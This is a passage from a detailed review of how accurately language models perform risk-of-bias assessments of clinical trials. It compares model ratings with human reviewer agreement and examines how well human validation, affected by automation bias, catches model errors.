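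Even in the best case, 29% of the derived judgements differed from the experts' ratings. Code had already applied the rules to these answers, so only better answers or better rules could improve the judgements further. The RoB 1 trials suggest a similar limit, because models that had found nearly the same sentences as the human assessors still gave a different rating in 19% to 40% of cases.

### Why 45% consistency does not mean 45% accuracy

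Huang, Tang and colleagues emphasise another figure, Gemini 3.1 Pro's "end-to-end consistency" of 45.13%. It is easy to mistake this for accuracy, but no human rating enters into it. For a result to count as consistent, the model must do three things:

- mark a question "not applicable" exactly when the routing rules it out;
- give a direct judgement in all five domains that matches the one derived from its answers;
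- give an overall judgement that matches its most severe domain judgement.

A model could pass all three tests with every answer wrong. It could also fail them and still give the correct overall rating.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on each individual test. It handled 98.9% of the conditional questions correctly, its direct and derived judgements matched in 87.6% of domains, and 99.6% of its overall judgements followed from its domain judgements. The share of fully consistent results is much lower because a single mismatch makes the whole result inconsistent.

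Most of the drop comes from Domain 2. The match rates for Domains 1 to 5 were 95.1%, 58.5%, 87.9%, 97.5% and 99.1%. Their product is 47%, close to the 46.75% of results in which all five domains matched. Without Domain 2, the product would be 81%.

Some of these mismatches may not be errors under RoB 2. In one of the paper's printed examples, participants and carers knew who was receiving a treatment delivered by a nurse. The model answered that no deviations arose because of the trial context and that the analysis was appropriate, and it rated Domain 2 "low". The benchmark counts this as a violation because its own rule gives "some concerns", but the official algorithm gives "low" for these answers.

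In another example, the model rated four domains "some concerns" and the trial "high" overall. The benchmark counts this as a violation too, although the official guidance allows "high" when several domains raise concerns.

If the benchmark's code used the same Domain 2 rule throughout, it understated consistency in the domain that most affects the total, and it probably also made some derived judgements wrong. A risk of separation is that a mistake in the code affects every trial with the same answers. But separation also allows a reader who has the answers and the rule to find the mistake, as in this case.

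### Two analyses that conflict

An appendix to the same paper appears to reverse its accuracy comparison, which put derived judgements ahead by 2.9 percentage points. The appendix covers 2,769 domain judgements by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the direct judgement was right in 635 of them, and only the derived one in 170. On these counts, direct judgements were more accurate by 16.8 percentage points.

The two results cannot both be true of the same judgements. If one judgement is right and the other wrong, they must differ, so there should be at least 805 differences. But according to the paper's consistency measure, the two differed in only 12.4% of cases, or about 343. The discrepancy is clearest in Domain 5, where exactly one judgement was correct in 174 cases, according to the appendix, but the two differed in only about five.

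The appendix must therefore use a different definition of the derived judgement, or contain an error. The paper gives only one definition, so the conflict is unresolved. It is safer to rely on the accuracy comparison, because its figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are compatible with the consistency measure in every domain. In both analyses, this model's derived judgements are more accurate than its direct ones in Domain 2, by 11 points in one and 9 in the other.

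### Evidence from other rule-based decisions

RoB 2 has a fixed number of questions, so these studies cannot show how the length of a procedure affects the result. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) varied the length in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, using artificial intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions. They compared a model that applied the rules in its prompt with a hybrid system, in which a model interprets text and a rule engine decides.

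The hybrid was right in all 770 runs. With up to 48 questions, the model alone was right in at least 58 of 60 runs, but this fell to 39 of 60 at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. The version of RoB 2 with 22 questions is much shorter than the procedures on which accuracy fell, so its length alone should not cause a strong model to fail.

That result came from a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. In another test, a model without reasoning decided 10 of 30 conversations correctly by itself, but all 30 as part of the hybrid.

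Handschuh and colleagues also list four situations in which a model alone did as well as the hybrid or better:

- **Few rules.** This is the result for interviews of up to 48 questions.
- **Easy documents and a strong model.** In a review of five clear documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs, at 0.28 cents per case compared with 0.72 for the hybrid, and in a third of the time.
- **Cost as the only concern.** The hybrid's cost advantage in long conversations disappeared once the team included the provider's discount for repeated input.
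- **A model that quotes badly.** A small model with 8 billion parameters extracted 60% of values correctly alone but 45% in the hybrid, because a rule rejected any value without an exact quotation and so discarded correct ones.

The last of these matters for risk-of-bias software that accepts an answer only with a matching quotation. That rule may catch invented evidence, but it can also make a weaker model less accurate.

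In compiling complete lists from 100 agreements, the hybrid answered all 10 questions correctly, while the model alone, set to low effort, produced no exact list in six attempts. These results come from the developers of the rule engine, mostly with artificial material and one family of models. The design they call "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose" has not been measured separately.

Rules with nested exceptions are closer to RoB 2's Domain 2. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested several sets of such rules, including an invented law on spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), except on orbital missions (C), but anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless (D). An applicant meets the requirement if A or D or (B and not C) is true.

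A 59-year-old applicant with 1,000 hours and no licence meets the requirement through D, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs. In March 2026, the model decided 61 of 68 spacecraft cases correctly, while the team's rule engine decided all 68 correctly. The team took the correct answers from the rules, so the engine's score shows only that its answers matched those rules. Simpson and colleagues, whose company makes the engine, acknowledge that correct execution cannot make up for wrongly written rules.

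Telling the model to consider each exemption separately did not solve the problem. It wrongly rejected fewer applicants but wrongly approved 20, and its score fell to 44. But by April, with the original prompt and under the same model name, it scored 67 of 68. GPT-5.4's two errors on 58 insurance cases had also disappeared. An accuracy advantage measured in one month may therefore be gone by the next, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse, falling from 62 correct spacecraft cases to 60.

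The same study includes a fairer comparison on tasks from LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tests. The same model either answered the whole question or only extracted the facts and left the decision to the engine. On 94 questions about hearsay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 72 right alone and 85 with the engine, while Claude Opus 4.7 got 78 right alone and 81 with the engine. On 50 questions about a court's jurisdiction over a person, both models got 46 right alone and 49 with the engine.

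The team had chosen these tasks because they combine several conditions, and had seen the test questions while writing the rules. On six tasks chosen at random, most of which depend on a single condition, the engine's overall advantage over the two Claude models was small and not statistically significant.

The largest difference is in medicine. Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an LLM Pipeline Exceeding Physician-documented Cardiovascular Risk Scores*, tested how well six models calculated three standard risk scores from the clinical reports of 179 patients with atrial fibrillation and 76 with severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The table shows agreement with expert-checked scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the root mean squared error, which measures typical error and gives extra weight to large mistakes.

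| Method | Agreement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Model extracts the data, code calculates | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Model with retrieved reference material | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Treating physicians | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Separation does not explain all of this gain, because the pipeline also gave the models expert-selected knowledge. The task also differs from RoB 2 because risk scores require arithmetic, which language models often get wrong, whereas RoB 2 only requires the model to follow a chart.

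### When to expect a gain

For RoB 2, having the procedure derive the judgement is most likely to improve accuracy when a model answers the questions well but applies the rules badly. This was true of the three models in LogiMed-RoB that were weakest at giving judgements directly and, to a lesser extent, of stronger models in Domain 2. Code can also correct Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tendency to choose "some concerns".

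When a model already follows the algorithm, the only benefit of having the procedure derive the judgement is that readers can inspect it. In Domain 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro's direct and derived judgements matched 99% of the time, so the choice between them hardly affected accuracy. A reader can recompute the derived judgement, and if an answer is wrong, the mistake is on record.

A review team can easily find out which situation applies to its own model. It can get both the direct and the derived judgement for a sample of trials and count how often they differ, which sets an upper limit on how much deriving the judgement in code could improve accuracy. A person can then read the trials where the two differ to see which judgement was right.

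## How accurate are the model's answers, given that human reviewers also disagree?

A derived judgement still depends on the model's answers. Most studies test a model by comparing its ratings with a human reference judgement, but people who assess the same trial often disagree.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters choose the same rating. It can mislead when one rating is very common. If two people rate nearly every trial "low", their ratings will usually match even if they never notice the same problem.

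Cohen's kappa allows for this by estimating how often the raters would match by chance, given how often each of them uses each rating:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 trials from 50 published meta-analyses. A panel of three reviewers rated each trial again without seeing the published rating. The table compares the two sets of human ratings for Domain 4, which covers how the trial measured its outcome. It groups "some concerns" and "high" as "not low".

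| | Panel: low | Panel: not low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review authors: low | 35 | 12 | 47 |
| Review authors: not low | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 37 | 13 | 50 |

The review authors and the panel agreed on 36 of the 50 trials, or 72%. The review authors rated 94% of the trials "low" and the panel rated 74% "low". By chance, both would choose "low" for 69.56% of trials (0.94 × 0.74) and "not low" for 1.56% (0.06 × 0.26), a total of 71.12%. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.7112) ÷ (1 − 0.7112), or 0.03.

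Kappa is this low because the panel and the review authors agreed almost entirely on trials in which neither saw a problem. At least one of them saw a problem in 15 trials, but both did in only one. In Domain 1, the same calculation gives 82% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, because the panel also saw a problem in all seven trials that the review authors had rated "not low".

Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, gives partial credit for near misses, such as "low" against "some concerns". Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, and Gwet's coefficients are less sensitive to one rating being very common. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026), two experienced reviewers gave the same rating in 81.2% of cases. Their weighted kappa was 0.138, "poor"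 on the paper's scale, but their Gwet coefficient was 0.964, or "almost perfect". Their final consensus was "low" in 92% of cases, so the higher figure is weak evidence that they would spot the same flawed studies.

### How far human reviewers agree

Minozzi and colleagues (2020) asked four reviewers to apply RoB 2 independently to 70 outcomes from 70 trials on unrelated topics. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues report that the four reviewers' Fleiss' kappa was only 0.16 for the overall judgement. Gandhi and colleagues report that it was 0.04 for Domain 2, which covers deviations from the intended treatment.

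In a later study by Minozzi's group, four raters assessed 80 results from 16 trials on a similar topic. During a practice round, their kappa for the overall judgement was −0.15. After they wrote instructions for applying RoB 2 to that topic, kappa rose to 0.42. The raters also had more practice by then, so the instructions may not explain the whole improvement.

Still, the result suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how people interpret the questions. A model also has to interpret them. If its prompt contains only the general guidance, it has to choose between "no" and "no information" when a report doesn't mention deviations, without being told which answer this review team uses.

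In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) cite a range of 16% to 81% for agreement between human reviewers, apparently taking Minozzi's kappa of 0.16 for a percentage. They conclude that their model's 51% agreement is well above that of some human reviewers. But a kappa of 0.16 can occur when percentage agreement is much higher. Gandhi and colleagues also found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16 for the overall judgement, across the review authors, the panel and a model, although each pair agreed on between 36% and 54% of trials.

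Reviewers on the same team agree more often than reviewers on different teams. Members of Gandhi and colleagues' panel agreed on 70% of overall judgements before they discussed their differences (kappa 0.56). The panel's final ratings matched the published ones for only 54% of trials (kappa 0.36). The panel was also stricter, rating 22% of trials "high", compared with 12% in the published reviews.

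A simpler tool might reduce disagreement. Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues tested ROBUST-RCT, the alternative to RoB 2 that leaves the final step to a person, in *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (2026). The preprint, *Assessment of Bias in Clinical Trials with LLMs Using ROBUST-RCT*, reports a kappa of 0.49 between human reviewers before consensus (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.60). That is higher than the values it cites for RoB 2, but the interval includes the 0.42 that Minozzi's raters reached with written instructions.

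### How models compare with human ratings

The first tests used models that are now old. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues ran Claude 2 in February 2024, and Rose and colleagues ran ChatGPT-4o a year later, giving it only the methods section of each trial report. In spring 2025, Nyrhi and colleagues compared four models and Gandhi and colleagues tested ChatGPT o3. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and two older models on trials from one Cochrane review about preventing mental disorders.

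The table gives the results for the overall judgement. The kappas are only roughly comparable, because some of them give credit for near misses.

| Study | Model | Trials and tool | Reference judgement | Matching ratings | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 | 100, RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews | 41% | 0.22 |
| Rose and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | 75, RoB 1 | Cochrane reviews | 51% | 0.22 |
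| Nyrhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok 3 | 100, RoB 2 | Meta-analyses in leading journals | – | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3 | 50, RoB 2 | Published meta-analyses | 36% | 0.14 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3 | 50, RoB 2 | New panel | 46% | 0.23 |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 97, RoB 2 | One Cochrane review | 91% | 0.78 |

Newer models have superseded every model in the table. None of these studies covers a model released since mid-2026, so the figures describe earlier models, and current ones may perform better.

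Some of the results were weak even for their time. Reviewers had rated 53 of Rose and colleagues' 75 trials "high", so a program that always answered "high" would have matched 71% of the ratings. ChatGPT-4o matched 51% and rated 12 of those 53 trials "low". It did better on randomisation alone, matching 79% of ratings with a kappa of 0.54. Rose and colleagues suggest this is because reviewers can assess randomisation methods more objectively than other domains.

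The models tested by Nyrhi and colleagues also did better with RoB 1, where kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.39. The researchers point out that trained reviewers typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20 with RoB 2, not far above the best model's score. These human and model scores are not directly comparable, because Minozzi's raters worked alone, while Nyrhi and colleagues compared the models with published ratings. The trials also differed, and kappa depends on how common each rating is in the sample.

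GPT-5's result stands out, but it may reflect the trials as much as the model's ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, matched 74% of the overall judgements in the same test, which suggests that these trials were unusually easy to rate. The Cochrane review came out in 2023, two years before GPT-5, so the review's ratings could have been in GPT-5's training data.

In several studies, the models were stricter than people, mainly about missing information. Adam and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 128 observational studies of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, using a tool with four ratings from "low" to "high". The model was stricter than the reviewers in 33% of ratings and more lenient in 3%. About 40% of the serious conflicts arose because the model marked a study down for not mentioning something, while the reviewers assumed it had been done acceptably.

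Gandhi and colleagues told ChatGPT o3 to rely strictly on reported information, and they suspect that this stopped it from looking up trial registries, which their panel did consult. Nyrhi and colleagues' models failed to retrieve public protocols even when told to. The disagreement also had other causes. When the team filled in the published Domain 5 rating for trials without an available protocol, kappa for the overall judgement rose from 0.12 to 0.19 for DeepSeek v3 but barely changed for ChatGPT o3.

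Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, ran the model o3-mini-high, also now superseded, on 29 trials and examined why its ratings differed from those of Cochrane reviewers. Of 74 mismatches in domain ratings, 19 arose because the model and the reviewers had taken different facts from the report. In the other 55, they had the same facts but judged them differently. For example, reviewers inferred from "centralized randomization" that a trial had concealed its allocation, but the model chose "some concerns" because the report did not contain the words "allocation concealment".

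### When the human reviewers agree

Human disagreement does not explain all of the models' poor results. In *BMJ Digital Health & AI* (2026), Wang, Murad and Rajjo used ROBINS-I to test Claude, Gemini and GPT on 171 non-randomised studies. They included only studies that two independent human teams had given the same domain ratings, which should remove many of the ambiguous cases. They also ran each model twice and scored it only where its two ratings matched.

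Both choices favour the models, but the best model, Gemini, matched the human overall judgement in only 40% of studies, and GPT matched it in 23%. These mismatches are harder to attribute to differences between reviewers, although two teams can agree and still be wrong.

Claude gave the same rating twice in 79.5% to 98.0% of cases, depending on the domain, but its agreement with the human reviewers ranged from 14.4% to 68.5%. A model can be very consistent without being accurate. In Adam and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini gave the same rating all five times in 62% of cases, and using the most frequent of the five ratings left its agreement with the reviewers almost unchanged at 64%.

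The abstract of the ROBINS-I study gives 40.0% agreement for Gemini's overall judgement, but a Gwet coefficient of 0.672. A coefficient that subtracts chance agreement cannot exceed the raw agreement, so this one probably includes partial credit for near misses. The study's percentages are easier to interpret than its coefficients.

The abstract does not give the model versions. Adam and colleagues cite a comparison in the same journal, almost certainly this one, that used GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3 Fast and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have replaced these as well.

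### What a mismatch shows

When a model's rating differs from a published one, either or both may be wrong. Gandhi and colleagues published every rating, so readers can count who agreed with whom. ChatGPT o3 differed from the published overall judgement in 32 of the 50 trials. The new panel gave the same rating as the review authors in 14 of these, the same as the model in 10, and a different rating from both in eight. If the published ratings had been the only reference, all 32 would have counted as errors by the model.

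Agreement between the model and the review authors doesn't prove that their rating is accurate either. They agreed on 18 trials, and the panel gave a different rating for five of them.

Published ratings sometimes contain plain mistakes. Lai and colleagues found a typing error affecting three domains of one trial in a Cochrane review. They wrote to the review team, got no reply, then corrected the error and recalculated the scores. The model's accuracy in Domain 2 rose from 69.0% to 72.4% in the first run. In the second run it fell from 82.8% to 79.3%, because the model's answer had happened to match the typing error and been counted as correct.

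An editor assigning responsibility for a validated rating may compare it with the one in a Cochrane review. Whether or not the ratings match, the editor cannot tell from this comparison alone if the model erred or the validator was careless. To decide who was wrong, someone has to check the trial report and the rules the review team had adopted.

### Choosing a reference judgement

Published ratings are the easiest reference to obtain, and reviewers produced them without any knowledge of the model. Comparing a model's answers with them shows how well it reproduces the judgements that review teams publish, but not whether those judgements are right. The ratings also combine the conventions of many teams, and the reviewers may have used documents that the model never received. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues gave Claude 2 the main article and a condensed protocol or registry entry, while the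 Cochrane reviewers could consult supplements and further articles.

A model may have memorised published ratings. To reduce this risk, Eisele-Metzger and colleagues left the name RoB 2 out of the instructions in their main prompt. Gandhi and colleagues argue that memorisation would have produced much better agreement than they found. That is reasonable for their results, but it does not rule out memorisation when a model scores well.

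When researchers create a new expert consensus, they can control what the reviewers see and hide the model's ratings from them. They can also measure how often the reviewers agree before discussion, which is a fairer human benchmark than a kappa from other trials. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, the reviewers' agreement before discussion was 70%, while the model's agreement with the panel's final ratings was 46%. But panel members may share an interpretation that another team would reject. Gandhi and colleagues therefore describe their reference as a rigorous consensus, not objective truth.

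Adjudicating each disagreement comes closest to showing who was wrong. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues went back to the trial documents for all 18 cases in which Claude 2 and the Cochrane authors had given opposite ratings, one "low" and the other "high". They agreed with the Cochrane authors in six cases and never with Claude 2. In the other 12 they disagreed with both and would have chosen "some concerns".

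In Adam and colleagues' study, an expert reconsidered 85 ratings in which GPT-5-mini and the human consensus fell on opposite sides of the line between low and high risk. The expert agreed with the reviewers in 40 cases and with the model in 26, and chose a rating between the two in 19. Selection bias produced the most conflicts, and the split there was almost even, with 11 for the reviewers, 10 for the model and 10 in between. GPT-5-mini did much better than Claude 2, although the tool and the studies were also different.

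Both adjudications have the same two weaknesses. The adjudicators knew which rating came from the model and could read its explanation, which might have swayed them in either direction. They also examined only disagreements, so they could not find mistakes that the model and the reviewers shared. An adjudicator who did not know the source of each rating and also checked a sample of the agreements would avoid both problems.

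Rose and colleagues calculate how much human work is needed if a model replaces one of two reviewers and another person settles every disagreement. When the reviewer and the model agree 51% of the time, each trial needs an average of 1.49 human assessments, compared with 2.19 for two people who agree 81% of the time. The calculation counts only labour, not the mistakes that the reviewer and the model share. Those mistakes go uncorrected because nobody looks at a trial again when the two agree.

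### When ratings match but the reasons differ

Two raters can reach the same overall judgement for different reasons, because one "high" domain is enough to make a trial "high" overall. In Gandhi and colleagues' sample, the review authors and the panel both rated a 2021 trial by Chawanpaiboon "high". But the review authors had rated Domains 3 and 4 "low" and Domain 5 "high", while the panel had rated all three the reverse. A study that compared only overall judgements would count this as agreement.

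To test the models' reasons directly, Liang and colleagues used software to retrieve five passages from the trial report for each answer or judgement a model gave. GPT-5 then classified the passages as supporting the model's statement, contradicting it or being inconclusive, and had to quote the text it relied on. On average, it found support for only 64% of its own statements, although its overall judgements matched the Cochrane ratings 91% of the time.

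The other 36% were not necessarily wrong, because the software may have missed the relevant passage. Support rates rose when it retrieved five passages instead of one. An answer of "no information" is especially hard to confirm from retrieved passages because it is a claim about the whole report. GPT-5 was also judging its own statements, and the team did not use a second judge to settle borderline cases.

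The gap still matters for answerability, because a reviewer cannot defend a particular rating by citing how often the model agrees with other reviewers.

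## Does human validation catch the errors?

A validator is supposed to catch the model's mistakes before they reach the review. How well this works depends on what the validator looks at, because "a person checked it" can describe at least four different activities.

### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the final rating | A rating that clashes with what the validator already knows about the trial | Wrong answers behind a plausible rating |
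| Checking each answer against its quoted evidence | An answer that contradicts its quotation, or a quotation that is not in the report | Relevant text that the model did not quote |
| Answering first, then seeing the model's answer | Any question on which the two differ | Mistakes that both make |
| Checking a random sample | How often the whole process goes wrong, and mistakes that recur | Individual errors outside the sample |

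Approving the final rating is the quickest check and the weakest. Suppose the model marks the nasal-spray trial's allocation as concealed when the correct answer is "no information". The overall rating is "some concerns" either way, because the trial has no analysis plan on record, so a validator who sees only that rating has no reason to suspect an error.

Checking a model's answers against its quotations exposes contradictions between the two, but the check works only if the model has quoted the right text. Chintalapati and colleagues tested their retrieval software against paragraphs that human reviewers had picked out as evidence. The software ranked the reviewers' paragraph in its top three 45.5% of the time and in its top ten 67.8% of the time. Another paragraph may contain the same information, so the software is probably somewhat better than these figures suggest. Still, a validator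 who reads only the top three paragraphs will often miss the one that a reviewer relied on.

A validator who answers before seeing the model's answer has to read the report, so this check saves little time. A team could limit it to the few questions that matter most, such as the one about allocation concealment.

A team checks a sample of trials to learn roughly how common errors are, and it may also notice a fault that affects many trials, such as a wrong rule in the code. Even if it checks 20 of its 100 trials perfectly, it corrects none of the errors in the other 80. A team that finds no errors in a small sample of 30 ratings can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 10%. None of the experiments described below tested checking a sample.

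### How many errors remain

The following figures are an illustration, not a result from any study. Suppose a model answers all 22 signalling questions for a trial, each with an 83.2% chance of being right, which is how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the reviewers in the test by Huang and colleagues. On average, 3.7 answers will be wrong. The table shows what remains after validation if errors are independent and the validator never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

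| Share of errors the validator catches | Wrong answers left | Chance that every answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 2% |
| 30% | 2.6 | 6% |
| 70% | 1.1 | 32% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 69% |

Even a validator who catches 90% of the errors would leave at least one wrong answer in about three trials out of ten. A more accurate model would help as much as a good validator. With 95% accuracy and no validation, it would give 1.1 wrong answers per trial, the same number as in the 70% row.

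Real validators also change some right answers to wrong ones. If the validator who catches 90% of errors also wrongly changes 2% of the 18.3 right answers, this adds almost 0.4 errors and doubles the number of errors that remain. The figure of 22 questions is a maximum, because the routing skips some questions in most trials.

Which answers are wrong matters more than how many. Under the Domain 1 rules, answering "no information" instead of "yes" about the random sequence doesn't change the judgement, but a wrong "no" about concealment makes the whole result "high". A validator could correct three errors in a trial that don't affect the judgement and miss the one that does.

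Before a person validates the rating, software can change each answer in turn, reapply the flowchart and list the answers that change the rating. The validator can then check those answers against the full report. This would miss some dangers, because two errors may change the rating only in combination, and a changed answer may bring in further questions that the model has not yet answered. But it would direct the validator's limited time to the answers where an error does most harm, which is impossible when a model gives a rating directly.

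### What the studies with reviewers measured

Several teams have had reviewers check a machine's risk-of-bias assessments and have measured time, agreement or the accuracy of the final ratings. No team's main results included the share of the machine's errors that the reviewers caught.

*Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* reports the first large test, a randomised user study of RobotReviewer, the program trained on Cochrane ratings. Each of 41 reviewers assessed four trial reports, two with the program's suggestions and two without, in random order. Assessments took an average of 755 seconds with suggestions and 824 seconds without. After allowing for differences between reviewers, assistance made the work 25% faster (95% confidence interval 8% to 38%). Reviewers left 301 of the 328 suggested ratings (about 92%) unchanged.

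Reviewers may have accepted so many suggestions because the program was nearly always right or because they trusted it too much. If only the 27 ratings they changed were wrong, they caught every error. But the 2015 version of RobotReviewer gave ratings that differed from those of Cochrane reviewers 29% of the time. If 29% of these suggestions were wrong too, reviewers caught at most 28% of the errors. The second scenario is probably too pessimistic, because the program had improved by 2019 and some differences from Cochrane ratings are not errors. The study cannot show which scenario is closer to the truth.

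The study's argument that reviewers did not approve the program's suggestions carelessly is that they still spent more than 12 minutes on each assisted report and edited more than a third of the highlighted passages. This is good evidence that they read those passages, but weaker evidence that they looked for ones the program had missed. One concern in the feedback was that highlighting might distract reviewers from the rest of the paper.

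*Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022), a later randomised trial, came closer to measuring errors. Seven review teams assessed 145 studies for their own reviews. For each study, one of the two reviewers, chosen at random, received a form that RobotReviewer had already filled in, while the other started with a blank one. Assisted assessments were accurate 88.8% of the time and unassisted ones 90.2%, a difference of 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval from 9.3 points worse to 6.5 points better). Assistance saved an average of 1.4 minutes, but the confidence interval included a possible slowdown.

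This is the best evidence that people can check a machine's ratings without much loss of accuracy, but it does not show what happens when the validator works alone, because every study also had a second reviewer who had not seen the suggestions. Eight of the 15 teams that joined did not finish, and those that did may have been unusually conscientious. The result also depends on what accuracy was scored against. If it was the two reviewers' consensus, an assisted reviewer who accepted a wrong suggestion and then persuaded the other reviewer would count as accurate.

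*Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* measured how often six reviewers at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health agreed with RobotReviewer on 26 trials in two ongoing reviews. They accepted 133 of its 160 ratings (83%), and the final consensus matched 130 of their own 160 individual ratings (81%). RobotReviewer therefore did about as well as an individual reviewer. But the reviewers were told to read its ratings, which may have influenced both their own ratings and the consensus. The study did not compare the time spent with and without RobotReviewer, because neither project leader wanted a fully manual comparison group.

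Thirteen of the 27 corrections to RobotReviewer concerned whether the people assessing the outcome knew who had received which treatment, although the reviewers corrected each other least often on that question. In eight of the 160 cases, the program had rated the risk "low" and the final consensus was less favourable. Uncritical approval in those cases would have made a trial look sounder than the reviewers thought it was. Experienced and inexperienced reviewers made similar numbers of corrections.

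### What users of ROBOTO2 changed

ROBOTO2 users intervened far more often. Chintalapati and colleagues had two reviewers assess 276 trials with the tool in early 2024, when it used the now outdated model GPT-3.5. The reviewers replaced 42.4% of the model's answers and edited 28.7% of its explanations. The model's uncorrected answers would have led to 101 "high" ratings, but after the corrections there were 47.

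These reviewers clearly did not approve everything the model proposed, since they replaced 50.8% of its answers in Domain 1. But the number of changes is a poor measure of the number of errors caught. On a separate set of trials that people had assessed by hand, the same model scored 0.82 out of 1 for Domain 1, with "yes" and "probably yes" counted as the same answer. Many of the reviewers' changes were therefore probably between "yes" and "probably yes", which cannot affect the rating, or reflected the reviewer's preferences.

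A small test within the same project supports the second explanation. Two reviewers used ROBOTO2 independently on the same 20 trials, and their kappa across 440 questions was only 0.40. If both had accepted the model's answers, they would have agreed almost perfectly. They had made their own judgements, which often differed. Where they disagreed on a question with a single right answer, at least one of them must have left or introduced an error. One reviewer tended to be stricter, and the two reached full agreement after going back to the official guidance together.

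A more recent test with RoB 2 mainly measured time. *Evaluation of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk of Bias Assessments for Supporting Systematic Reviews* (Lunan, Thurairajah and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultancy's review of 24 studies on movement disorders. The AI tool's accuracy was 0.71, and its most consistent mistakes were on blinding and on whether the analysis kept participants in the right groups. Checking and correcting its work took a person eight minutes per study, compared with 30 minutes for a manual assessment. Including time spent writing and testing the prompts raised the average to 23 minutes.

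Eight minutes for 22 questions is about 22 seconds per question. This is enough time to compare an answer with a quotation, but not to search a long trial report for text that the tool overlooked. Lunan and colleagues do not report how accurate the ratings were after the human check, so it is not clear whether saving time made them less accurate.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion that one's own check would have shown to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of evidence on AI risks, describes two ways automated systems mislead people. Users overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on incorrect advice. In risk-of-bias assessment, a validator might overlook a high dropout rate because the model did not mention it, or accept an incorrect "yes" on concealment because the model proposed it. According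 to the same review, the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Researchers can measure automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so even the very experienced were wrong more often than right.

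The same summary describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. A validator may therefore be misled just as easily by a colleague's draft rating, so having a second person check the first person's work is not a safe standard of comparison. Independent assessment avoids this problem because neither reviewer sees the other's answers.

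The evidence that explanations help people catch a model's errors is poor. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites two relevant studies. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and showing the clinicians a visual explanation of the recommendation did not remove the effect. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

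A quotation from a source should be more useful than an explanation, because a person can compare it with the answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could then revise their own. This procedure combines the second and third kinds of check.

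The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 cases (35%) if one did.

These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random. A physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see its sources as supportive. But the pattern is consistent with a danger in risk-of-bias work. A validator could easily take the sentence about the pharmacy in the nasal-spray report as proof of allocation concealment, because the sentence really is in the report and is relevant.

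The published counts also imply that the physicians caught 34% of the model's errors. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians' final answer was right in 31 of these. In 44 of the 92, the physician had been wrong before seeing the model's answer, and all 44 final answers were wrong too. The physicians ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions in which the model was right. Their final answers were therefore less accurate than the model alone, at 82.6% against 87.5%.

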